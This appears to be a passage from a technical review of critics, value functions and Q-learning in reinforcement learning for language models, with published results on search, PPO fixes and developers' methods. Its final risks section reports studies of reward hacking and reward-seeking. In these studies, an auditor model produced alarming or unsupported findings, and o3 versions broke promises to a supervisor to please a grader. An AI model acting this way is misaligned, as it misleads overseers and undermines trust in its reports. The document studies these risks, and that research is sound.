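Value-guided search applies the values less often. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million solutions. They cut existing solutions to about 45,000 problems at random points and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, write 56 endings per problem. The network learned to predict whether that model would finish correctly, finish incorrectly or reach the length limit.

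During the search, the model extends each partial solution with two alternative blocks of 4,096 tokens, and the program keeps the higher-valued half of the resulting texts. The program then picks the final answer by a vote among the surviving solutions, weighted by value. The value network runs only at the end of each block, so it adds less than 1% to the computation.

On four sets of competition problems, the small model averaged 19.4% with a single answer and 45.7% with value-guided search. The abstract reports this result for 64 answers per problem, but the results table lists 256. Most of the gain came from voting. A plain majority vote among 256 answers scored 39.7%, and weighting the votes by value raised this to 43.2%. Judging half-written solutions therefore added the remaining 2.5 points.

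Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked better than shorter ones, possibly because the network's value estimates are noisy. Two short continuations may differ in true value by less than the network's errors, and shorter blocks require more choices, each of which gives the search another chance to select an overestimate. With perfect estimates, choosing more often should do no harm.

The learned values are also specific to a particular model. When Wang and colleagues used the same network to guide a 14-billion-parameter model, search beat plain voting by only 1.4 points on average, and on AIME 2025 it scored 7.4 points lower. They suggest that the larger model's solutions differed too much from those in the network's training data, and they recommend training a new value network for a stronger model. A similar problem arises throughout reinforcement learning with a critic, because the policy that the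 critic evaluates keeps changing.

### Biased starts and fading rewards

PPO usually estimates a token's advantage as a weighted sum of the changes in value from that token onward, with the same weights (1, λ, λ², ...) as KLQ's targets. With λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus V(s), so the critic is only a baseline. With λ = 0, the advantage is the change in value that the token caused, so its accuracy depends entirely on the critic.

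Two papers from ByteDance in 2025 examined why this fails on long solutions. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, which introduced VC-PPO, identified two faults. First, developers often initialise the critic from a reward model, which is trained to score finished answers, so the critic's first estimates for unfinished ones are biased. Second, the reward signal fades over long answers. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, the final reward has a weight of 0.6% for a token 100 places earlier and practically none for one 1,000 places earlier. VC-PPO trains the critic on the initial policy's answers before the policy changes, and it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets while keeping a lower λ for the policy.

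The second paper, *VAPO*, moves the policy's λ closer to 1 as answers get longer. It reported a score of 60.4 on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter model, over 10 points above the published result for DAPO, which has no critic. VAPO combined these repairs with several other changes, including an extra loss that imitates correct answers, so the margin does not measure the effect of the critic alone.

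Later evidence suggests that setting λ even slightly below 1 makes a difference. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, chose λ = 0.999888, which leaves the first token of an 8,192-token answer with 40% of the final reward. In two training runs per setting, models trained with this value earned clearly more reward than those trained with λ = 1. A developer who compared only 0.95 with 1, as DeepSeek did for long answers in its R1 report, would have missed this improvement.

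### Critics that classify

A critic normally outputs one number and learns by minimising its squared error. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the number with probabilities for 101 bins that cover the possible values. The target is a narrow bell curve spread over the bins around the observed return, and the value estimate is the average of the bins weighted by their probabilities. PPO uses this estimate in the usual way, so the experiment changes only how the critic learns.

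On five sets of competition problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 256 answers to each problem, the average percentages were:

| Method | Correct per attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO, no critic | 16.0 | 42.3 |
| PPO, squared error | 15.9 | 38.5 |
| PPO, two bins | 15.5 | 45.7 |
| PPO, 101 bins with smoothing | 18.7 | 48.1 |

Training with the ordinary critic worked no better than training without a critic, even though the critic had been pretrained as in VC-PPO. A critic with smoothed bins raised the score per attempt by 2.9 points. It also added 2.2 points on questions that require a search engine and 1.9 points on mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Base. The two-bin version, which predicts the probability of success as Q♯ does on mathematics, did not improve the score per attempt, so treating values as classes does not by itself explain the gain.

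The same paper tested the critics' accuracy by stopping AIME 2024 solutions at four points and sampling 256 continuations from each. The average calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual success, was 18.4% lower with smoothed bins. In the worst-calibrated group of predictions, the gap was still 30 percentage points, down from 42.

*Start Classifying* also connects the gain to the balance between rewards and penalties. On AIME 2024, the ordinary critic gave failed answers an average advantage of −0.60 and successful ones +0.23, while the new critic gave them about −0.46 and +0.46. Correct advantages average zero over all answers, so the ordinary critic's ratio would be right if 72% of the answers had succeeded. Equal sizes therefore don't show accuracy by themselves, and the comparison with sampled continuations is better evidence.

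### Critics that see more than the policy

A critic is needed only during training, so it can read information the model will not have when it writes. Venkatraman and colleagues gave critics the correct answer, the solved grid of a Sudoku, or the other answers to the same prompt together with their rewards. A Sudoku critic that has the solution can judge a half-filled grid by comparing the two, instead of nearly having to solve the puzzle itself.

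The one restriction is that, given the text so far, the extra information must not depend on the token being evaluated. The critic's input may include other answers to the prompt, but not the rest of the same answer or its reward. Otherwise the critic could predict the reward exactly, the advantage would be zero everywhere, and the policy would learn nothing.

One study compared three baselines for training Qwen3-4B-Instruct in four setups: the group's average reward, an ordinary critic, and a critic with extra information. Training with the extra-information critic produced the highest reward in all four. Its lead over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, where the ordinary critic did worse than the group-average baseline. Both critics used λ = 1, so the gain came from less noisy updates rather than from bootstrapped credit for single tokens.

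The comparison held the number of answers constant, but not the hardware. Where the group average was an option, runs with critics used two more eight-GPU machines, which raised the total by 50% to 100%. Someone choosing between the methods would want to know what the group average achieves with the same machines, for example by sampling more answers.

The paper also proposes TETHER, which mixes the two simpler baselines:

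baseline = (1 − ρ) × average reward of the other answers + ρ × V(s)

The weight ρ starts at 0 and rises if the critic has predicted earlier rewards well. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It also beat the group average on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and on formal proofs, matched it on predicting what programs do, and lost to it on Sudoku. A developer can thus add a critic with little risk of worse results, but still needs the extra hardware to run it.

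### Reading values from the model's internal states

Of these critics, the one in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* needs the least compute. Its method, POISE, fits a linear regression on the policy's internal activations and its uncertainty about each token. The model already computes these signals when it writes an answer, so POISE adds almost no extra network. The regression predicts the average reward for the prompt, and POISE uses this prediction as a baseline.

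Since the activations depend on the answer, a baseline taken from them would bias that answer's update. POISE therefore generates two answers per prompt and uses each one's activations to set the baseline for the other. On seven mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, POISE scored 50.1%, while a version that took the baseline from the same answer scored 40.7%. PPO with a full critic scored 49.3%.

With Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 58.1 over 17 benchmarks in several fields, compared with 56.8 for DAPO. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the averages were 49.9 for POISE and 48.0 for DAPO. These results show that a model's activations contain a usable estimate of how hard a prompt is for it. The regression predicts only one number for the whole prompt, so the results do not show whether the activations also reveal the value of a half-written answer. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage,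 as in GRPO.

### In-context value learning

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of value estimates for half-written answers. Its critic reads up to 31 other answers to the same problem, each marked right or wrong, before it judges the current one. The average mark indicates how hard the problem is, and the texts of the answers show which lines of reasoning tend to succeed. Each doubling of the number of examples cut the critic's loss by about 10%.

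To measure accuracy, they stopped 16 solutions at nine points each and sampled eight continuations from every point. The mean squared errors were:

| Critic | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| With other answers | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the middle of a solution, the ordinary critic was less accurate than a constant guess of 0.5, whose squared error cannot exceed 0.25. The new critic was much better, although a squared error of 0.12 still corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample is small, with 48 stopping points in each third.

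Manvi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 answers with each method. These are the percentages correct:

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 |
| PPO, new critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 |
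| PPO, new critic, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 |

At λ = 0, training relies entirely on the critic's estimates for each token. With the ordinary critic, nearly all the benefit of training disappeared, while training with the new critic beat GRPO by 5 to 12 points. This result is the strongest evidence so far that accurate values for unfinished answers can speed up learning.

However, the comparison leaves out much of the resources the critic needed. The new critic had trained on a large set of earlier answers, 32 to each problem, and it read other answers to the same problems when it judged the 1,024. GRPO had neither set of answers. The critic also stayed fixed and judged each answer once, so the experiment does not show whether it would remain accurate as the policy changed.

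With λ = 0.99, the final reward has a weight of only 0.00004 at the first token of a 1,000-token solution, so this setting also doesn't represent learning from final outcomes, although Manvi and colleagues describe it that way. VC-PPO had already identified this fading signal. A run with λ = 1 would have been a better comparison.

### The dispute over reliable value models

Shortly before these 2026 studies, Alibaba's Qwen team left critics out of their analysis in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) because they had found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to devise general and scalable ways of obtaining reliable value models. The paper gives only this one sentence about the team's experience, with no measurements. Still, the team trains large models, and the paper's experiments used one with 30 billion parameters, while the 2026 critic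 studies trained models of at most 7 billion.

Measurements of ordinary critics partly support the Qwen team's claim. In-context value learning found that the ordinary critic was worse than a constant guess in the middle of a solution, and *Start Classifying* found large errors even after its improvement. *VAPO* is evidence against the claim at a larger scale, since it did well with a critic on a 32-billion-parameter model, but it tested only mathematics. The smoothed critic also counts against the claim, because it needs no special information and helped on both mathematics and search.

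Critics with extra information can be much more reliable, but they are less general, because someone has to supply a correct answer or the policy has to write many answers that a program can grade. Both are easy for mathematics but hard for a conversation with a customer. POISE has little bearing on the dispute if a reliable value model must score every token, as Zheng and colleagues define it. Q♯ and value-guided search are only partly relevant, because their networks predict the success of a fixed model, which is easier than predicting the success of a policy in training. The search results with the 14-billion-parameter model suggest that such predictions can quickly stop being useful.

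### The current policy's value and the best policy's

All the critics used in training estimate the current policy's value, as Sarsa does, rather than the best policy's, as Q-learning does. The two values can respond very differently to a mistake. Suppose an arithmetic slip early in a solution lowers the model's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.05. A critic's estimate should fall by the same amount. The best policy would correct the slip, so without a KL penalty its value would stay at 1 as long as there was room to recover, and even perfectly accurate Q-values would do little to identify the step that went wrong. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy's value would fall from 0.93 to 0.70.

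The best policy's values are also harder to check. Researchers can measure the current policy's chance of success to within about 3 percentage points by sampling 256 continuations, but they have no best policy to sample from. The formula behind Q♯ allows an indirect test because it needs only the reference model's continuations, but rare successes dominate the result. If one continuation in a thousand succeeds, the soft value at β = 0.1 is 0.31. A sample of 256 would contain no success about 77% of the time, giving an estimate of 0, while a sample with one success would give an estimate of about 0.45.

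## What AI developers are known to use

Most developers that publish their training methods use GRPO or a close variant, so they don't train a value function. Their reports show which methods work well enough for a released model, but the developers rarely say which alternatives they tried.

### Methods in published reports

DeepSeek still uses GRPO, which its R1 model made popular. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trains separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, first by fine-tuning and then with GRPO. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model in training judges attempts against written criteria, replacing the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning also improves this judging. The judgements serve as rewards, not as estimates of what a half-written answer will earn.

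DeepSeek then merges more than ten specialists into one model by *on-policy distillation*, which replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. The final model writes its own answers, and training reduces the KL divergence of its next-token probabilities from those of the relevant specialist. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two specialists in the same way, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

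This stage gives the model guidance at every token without a critic. Under a KL penalty, a token's soft advantage, Q − V, equals β log(π*/π_ref). If a specialist were exactly the best policy for its reward, its probabilities would therefore show how good each possible next token is, but real specialists only approximate that policy. Earlier implementations used only the log ratio for the token the student had written, treating it as an advantage in a policy gradient. DeepSeek found this noisy and often unstable, so it compares the student's and teachers' probabilities across the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. To save memory, it stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the logits from it during training.

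Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. Microsoft trained it without a critic, using a version of GRPO whose main changes are to clipping. A token's probability can rise to 2.5 times its old value before clipping applies, compared with 1.2 times in the earlier PPO example, and this limit can increase to 5 times when the model's choices become too uniform.

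Microsoft also reused old text without Q-values. It collected about a million successful answers from earlier reinforcement learning runs, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. This is filtered fine-tuning on a large scale. Including answers that ended incorrectly worked about equally well, so the filter mattered little. Answers from very early in training made the results worse.

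ByteDance is an exception to the trend. Its April 2025 report on Seed1.5-Thinking, a reasoning model, lists critic pretraining and the other fixes from VAPO among its methods. The critic estimates the current policy's value, so the method is not Q-learning, but it shows that a developer can train a large model with a learned value function.

### Why most developers dropped the critic

Critics and value-based methods dominate other areas of reinforcement learning, but not language model training. Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, sampling many answers to the same prompt takes little compute, and their average reward can replace the critic's baseline. Second, a full-sized critic needs a lot of memory. At the 16 bytes per parameter implied by the earlier Adam example, a trainable critic the size of Microsoft's model would take about 16 terabytes.

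ReMax, an early method without a critic, uses the reward of the model's most probable answer as the baseline. According to Yang and colleagues, it halved memory use and doubled training throughput compared with PPO, and performed equally well on the tasks.

Developers also use policy gradients partly out of habit. A language model already outputs a policy, so these methods need little adaptation, and developers build on recipes that have worked before. DeepSeek kept its GRPO settings close to those of its previous models, and Microsoft started from DeepSeek's objective. Neither company cites a comparison with Q-learning as its reason for choosing GRPO. Nobody has published a test of TBRM or ReVal on a model with more than 7 billion parameters, so GRPO's success in these companies' larger models does not show that Q-learning would do worse there.

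The Qwen team's doubts about value models are a technical reason, but they appear in a research paper rather than in a report on a released model.

### Long agent tasks

The argument that sampling takes little compute is weaker when a model works on a task for hours using tools. Each attempt then takes much more compute than a mathematics answer, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so the next attempt cannot start from the same state. Also, if a model completes a task in only 2% of attempts, a group of 16 contains no success about 72% of the time, which gives GRPO no training signal. A critic could learn from other tasks which partial attempts are promising, and Q-learning could reuse old attempts. Digi-Q's results on phone tasks support this on a small scale.

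Sampling can also replace the critic, or value network, within an attempt. Yang and colleagues describe VinePPO, which estimates the value at points inside an answer by sampling new continuations from them. This multiplies the amount of text to generate and requires an environment that the developer can restore to its state partway through a task.

Long attempts also make training less on-policy, even when the developer doesn't intend this. Microsoft's system trains while other attempts are still running, so the longest attempts come from the most outdated versions of the model. Microsoft lowered its learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 9 × 10⁻⁷ for longer answers to limit the mismatch between these versions and the current model. Zheng and colleagues note that several versions of the model may even contribute to a single answer.

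Their experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, show why this is difficult. The model was a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the selected parameters change between generation and training, the ratio of new to old probabilities becomes unreliable. Training with several updates per batch needed both clipping and a technique that replays the original selection. TBRM might help here because its loss does not use the probability under the policy that wrote the text, but Yuan and colleagues did not test it on a mixture of experts.

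So far, developers have mostly adapted the existing recipe. Microsoft trained its specialist for coding and tool use with the same version of GRPO. It sampled a few attempts at each task first and completed the group only if the success rate fell within a set range. This avoids wasting computation on tasks that are too hard or too easy, but the model never trains on the hardest ones, where a critic might help most. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers still choose between these families by rules of thumb, and they call for systematic comparisons across short and long tasks.

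### The objective behind the Kimi models

The distinction between policy-based and value-based methods is less clear than their names suggest. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They present its algorithm as policy optimisation, and it has no value network. In each round, the ideal policy maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength τ, measured from the previous round's policy, π_old. Treating the whole answer y as one action, the formula for this policy gives a squared loss:

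[ R − τ log Z − τ log( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) ]²

The term τ log Z is the soft value of the prompt. In practice, Du and colleagues replace it with the average reward r̄ of the answers sampled for that prompt. Dividing the bracket by −τ then gives

[ r̄/τ + log( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) − R/τ ]²

Moonshot's loss is TBRM's with r̄/τ in place of v(x) and π_old in place of the fixed reference model. Yuan and colleagues call TBRM value-based because v(x) comes from the model's logits and changes during training, whereas Moonshot calculates r̄/τ from the sampled rewards. Both losses square a Bellman residual for the whole answer, without bootstrapping within it. Moonshot's model from January 2025 was therefore trained with a close relative of Q-learning, although no released model is labelled as using Q-learning.

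The average reward only approximates the soft value, and the approximation becomes exact only when τ is very large. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. At τ = 1, the soft value is 0.62, but the average is 0.5. The ideal policy would answer correctly 73% of the time, while minimising the loss with the average gives 71%. At τ = 0.1, using the average would give 0.33% wrong answers instead of the ideal 0.0045%. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that losses of this kind are generally biased and bounds the error using the squared gap between the baseline in use and the ideal one. The example suggests that the bias makes each round change the policy less than intended. Since every round starts from the latest policy, later rounds can continue the improvement.

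Du and colleagues left out a value network partly to save compute and partly because they wanted the model to try wrong steps and learn to recover from them. They hypothesise that an accurate value function would hinder this by penalising the wrong steps. This is only partly convincing, because a value function would also reward the recovery. If an error lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2 and the model then recovers and succeeds, the error receives an advantage of −0.3 and the recovery receives +0.8. The value function would still discourage the error, though, whereas Moonshot's method reinforces both the error and the recovery. The objection to value functions applies less to the best policy's values, which fall much less after an error that can still be corrected.

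Moonshot kept the squared loss for its next large model, later in 2025, and then moved away from it. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an objective with a separate term for each token. With A = R − r̄, ρᵢ for the ratio of new to old probability at token i, and dᵢ for its logarithm, the two versions maximise, up to constant factors:

| Version | Objective for one answer |
|---|---|
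| Kimi k1.5 | A Σ dᵢ − (τ/2)(Σ dᵢ)² |
| Kimi K2.5 | A Σ ρᵢ − τ Σ dᵢ² |

The first line is the squared loss multiplied out. Its penalty depends on the total change in an answer's probability, so an increase at one token can cancel a decrease at another. The second version penalises each token's change separately. If each of 1,000 tokens has a log ratio of 0.01, the squared total is 100, while the sum of the squares is 0.1. Without the products of different tokens' log ratios, the objective is no longer the square of a Bellman residual. K2.5's method is therefore better described as a policy gradient with a penalty on large changes.

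K2.5's training also excludes the policy gradient from any token whose log ratio falls outside a set range, whether the answer was good or bad. Moonshot found this essential for stable training on long tasks with tools. The change therefore addresses instability and differences between the generation and training software. Moonshot does not present it in the report as a judgement on value-based learning.

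### Companies that do not name their method

The companies with the strongest models have published the least about their algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 mentions RLHF but states that it omits details of the training method. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists human feedback and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes using more computing power for reinforcement learning and relying more on verifiable rewards. Neither the Anthropic nor the Google document names the algorithm that turns rewards into updates. These descriptions are compatible with PPO, GRPO or a form of Q-learning, so they do not show that the companies avoid Q-learning.

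### The Q* reports

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Its anonymous sources connected the letter with a project called Q*. One source said that the project's model could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, and that some people at OpenAI saw it as a possible breakthrough. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities. A source told The Verge, a technology news site, that the board had never received such a letter.

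Commentators linked Q* to Q-learning. In reinforcement learning, Q* is the standard symbol for the optimal Q-function, and A* is a well-known search algorithm, so many people guessed that OpenAI had combined Q-learning with search. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the project was probably an attempt at planning. Nathan Lambert suggested a search over reasoning steps, guided by a model that scores each step. OpenAI had published work on such a scoring model for mathematics six months earlier, so his guess was plausible, and it did not require Q-learning. The name alone does not show that the project used Q-learning, since developers can name a project after an idea they later drop.

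OpenAI has confirmed much less. Asked about Q* that same month, Altman declined to comment on what he called an "unfortunate leak", and in March 2024 he said the company was not ready to discuss it. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project had become "Strawberry", an effort to improve reasoning. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model that September, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown referred to it with a strawberry emoji. This supports the link between o1 and Strawberry, but the link between Strawberry and Q* rests on Reuters's reporting.

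OpenAI's announcement of o1 says that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use a chain of thought, and that its results improved with more training and more time to think. It doesn't name the algorithm or say whether OpenAI trained a value function. Better reasoning after reinforcement learning doesn't show that OpenAI trained one, because DeepSeek achieved it with GRPO, which doesn't use a value function.

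## Evidence on risks

Most experiments on the risks of training language models with rewards used policy gradients or did not name the algorithm. Their results also apply to Q-learning when the risk comes from a flawed reward, because every method that maximises that reward is exposed to its flaws. Risks that come from learned value estimates or reused text need separate tests, and researchers have run few.

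| Risk | Relation to Q-learning | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting errors in a learned reward | Common to all reward optimisation | Theory that covers Q-learning; experiments on other methods |
| Exploiting errors in the Q-values | Particular to methods that act on learned values | Theory; a few experiments on learned Q-values |
| Seeking the grader's approval | Probably common to all reward optimisation | Experiments on other or unnamed methods |
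| Manipulating users | Common, but Q-learning may make it worse | Theory; experiments on another method |
| Inheriting faults from old text | Made worse by reusing data | Theory; experiments on other methods |
| Learning to avoid interruption | Reduced by Q-learning under strict conditions | A proof for Q-values stored in a table |

### Two kinds of error

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0. The answer with the highest score then tends to have a positive error as well as high quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that its expected quality is

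score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average score of 4.6 but an average quality of 2.3. Q-learning chooses by an estimate of the score, which adds a second error. If that error is independent and also has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 5.6 and the average quality of the chosen answer falls to 1.9, so maximisation bias adds to the harm from a flawed reward.

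Training on newly generated text corrects a model's overestimate of an answer's score, because the model generates the answer, receives the actual score and lowers its estimate. It doesn't correct errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates an answer, the actual score is too high, and more training makes the answer more common.

In offline learning, nothing corrects errors in the Q-values. This probably explains why ArCHer collapsed on Twenty Questions when a policy gradient maximised the critic's estimates offline. The policy could not have been exploiting a reward model, because the reward came from the game's rules.

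### Over-optimisation curves

In the example, true quality rises more slowly than the score, but with a real reward model it can eventually fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in 2022, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90% of the labels. The researchers then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score.

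They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and constants a and b fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

PPO: d(a − b log d)

Both curves rise, peak and then fall. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a divergence of 4 and returns to its starting level at 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

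Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but it did not exploit the reward model more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

None of these runs used Q-learning. The closest evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers DPO and related methods. The PPO formula also fitted the results for these methods when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline in win rate.

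The logits of a DPO-trained model can be read as soft Q-values, so this result suggests that Q-learning would follow a similar curve. However, DPO does not bootstrap, so the experiment does not capture errors that spread from one token's value estimate to another's. There seems to be no published over-optimisation curve for KLQ, ShiQ or TBRM.

### How far the KL penalty helps

The KL penalty limits how strongly a policy can favour an overrated answer. If the reward model scores an answer 0.5 too high, the ideal policy multiplies that answer's odds by an extra factor of 2.7 when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5, and by an extra factor of 148 when β is 0.1.

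The penalty measures distance from the reference model, so a useful change and a harmful one can receive the same penalty. Suppose the reference model uses some trick in one answer out of a thousand. A policy that uses the trick every time could have a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. The models that Q♯ steered on mathematics had divergences between 2.7 and 8.7, so a limit that allows that kind of improvement can also allow a policy that always uses the trick.

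Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping PPO early. At a given divergence, it raised the small reward model's score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that ShiQ has no other guard against a flawed reward, so it remains exposed to one. They suggest that adding fresh answers to the training data might make the method more robust. This would help with errors in the Q-values, but not with errors in the reward unless somebody also relabelled the answers.

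Some value-based methods loosen the limit further. For example, when ReVal resets its reference model, the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model. ReVal's rewards came from checking answers to mathematics problems, so the same resets would be riskier with a reward model, which leaves more to exploit.

How much divergence is safe depends on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

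σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The bound applies to any policy that learns about quality only from those comparisons, so it covers Q-learning as well as PPO.

The formula implies that K should grow roughly as log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons allow only 2.3 more units of divergence. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the suggested limit is about 5.7, which is less than the divergence of a policy that always uses the one-in-a-thousand trick.

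Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. One of their two optimisation methods was policy tilting, which reweights the reference model's answers according to their reward, as the ideal policy of soft Q-learning does. The theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. Real reward models can wrongly score a whole class of answers, such as long or flattering ones, so a policy within the limit may still be exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

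Changing the reward may help more than changing the learning rule. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. The first reward was based on how concerning the findings were, and the second on whether the auditor had identified a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both, by producing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established.

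Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and used models with nothing to find for half of the training. Audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and the score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. Such comparisons are harder to combine with a replay buffer if each answer is compared with one from the current model, because stored rewards would go out of date as the model improved. Comparing every answer with a fixed reference answer would avoid this problem.

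### Reward-seeking

A model can exploit a reward, which is called *reward hacking*, without any idea of what a reward is. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program that learned to steer a racing boat in circles to collect points. *Reward-seeking* means that the model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that reasoning. This can also produce good behaviour. For instance, a model might decide against faking a test result only because it expects the grader to notice.

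In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test that does not depend on what a model writes about its reasons. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

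The researchers, from the safety laboratory Apollo Research and from OpenAI, applied the test to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Version | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
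| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, and it followed the grader over the company's leadership in both conditions. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model also moved towards the grader during training, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. Højmark and colleagues also tested another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, which shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33 percentage points. Versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

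The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not appear when the method was applied to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in size, data and amount of training, so this one negative result cannot show which difference matters.

OpenAI has not published o3's learning algorithm, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether reward-seeking depends on the algorithm. Q-learning trains a network to predict reward explicitly, but this alone does not make the model a reward-seeker in this sense, because a Q-value is only a number fitted to past scores. The model's behaviour would also have to change with its beliefs about the grader. Researchers could test the algorithm's effect directly by training the same model with TBRM and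 with GRPO on the same rewards, then applying the document method to both.

### How traits spread during training

Several groups have tried to predict which behaviours become more common in training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the weight of a behaviour under GRPO grows in each batch in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its average advantage. With one behaviour and one alternative, the logarithm of the behaviour's odds (its log-odds) then changes at a rate proportional to

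g p(1 − p)

where p is the behaviour's frequency and g is its lead in reward, in standard deviations. The log-odds of a trick that appears in half of the answers therefore rise about 250 times as fast as those of an equally rewarding one that appears in one answer out of a thousand. The team behind the report found that frequency before reinforcement learning and advantage under the reward, taken together, predicted changes in behaviour better than frequency alone.

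A replay buffer could help a model learn rare ways of fooling its grader more quickly. ReVal learned a hard problem in far fewer rounds of generation than GRPO because it could train repeatedly on its few successes. It would presumably learn just as quickly from a rare answer that fooled the grader. Nobody has measured this, but if it happens, the people supervising training would have fewer rounds in which to notice the problem.

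Varied training may favour reward-seeking over narrower shortcuts, because a shortcut that works in one environment earns reward only there, while considering what the grader wants can help in every environment. *Physics of RL* presents a simplified mathematical model of this argument, in which reward-seeking can become dominant from a very low starting probability if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common. The argument about varied training concerns what the training rewards rather than how the update works, so it should apply to Q-learning too.

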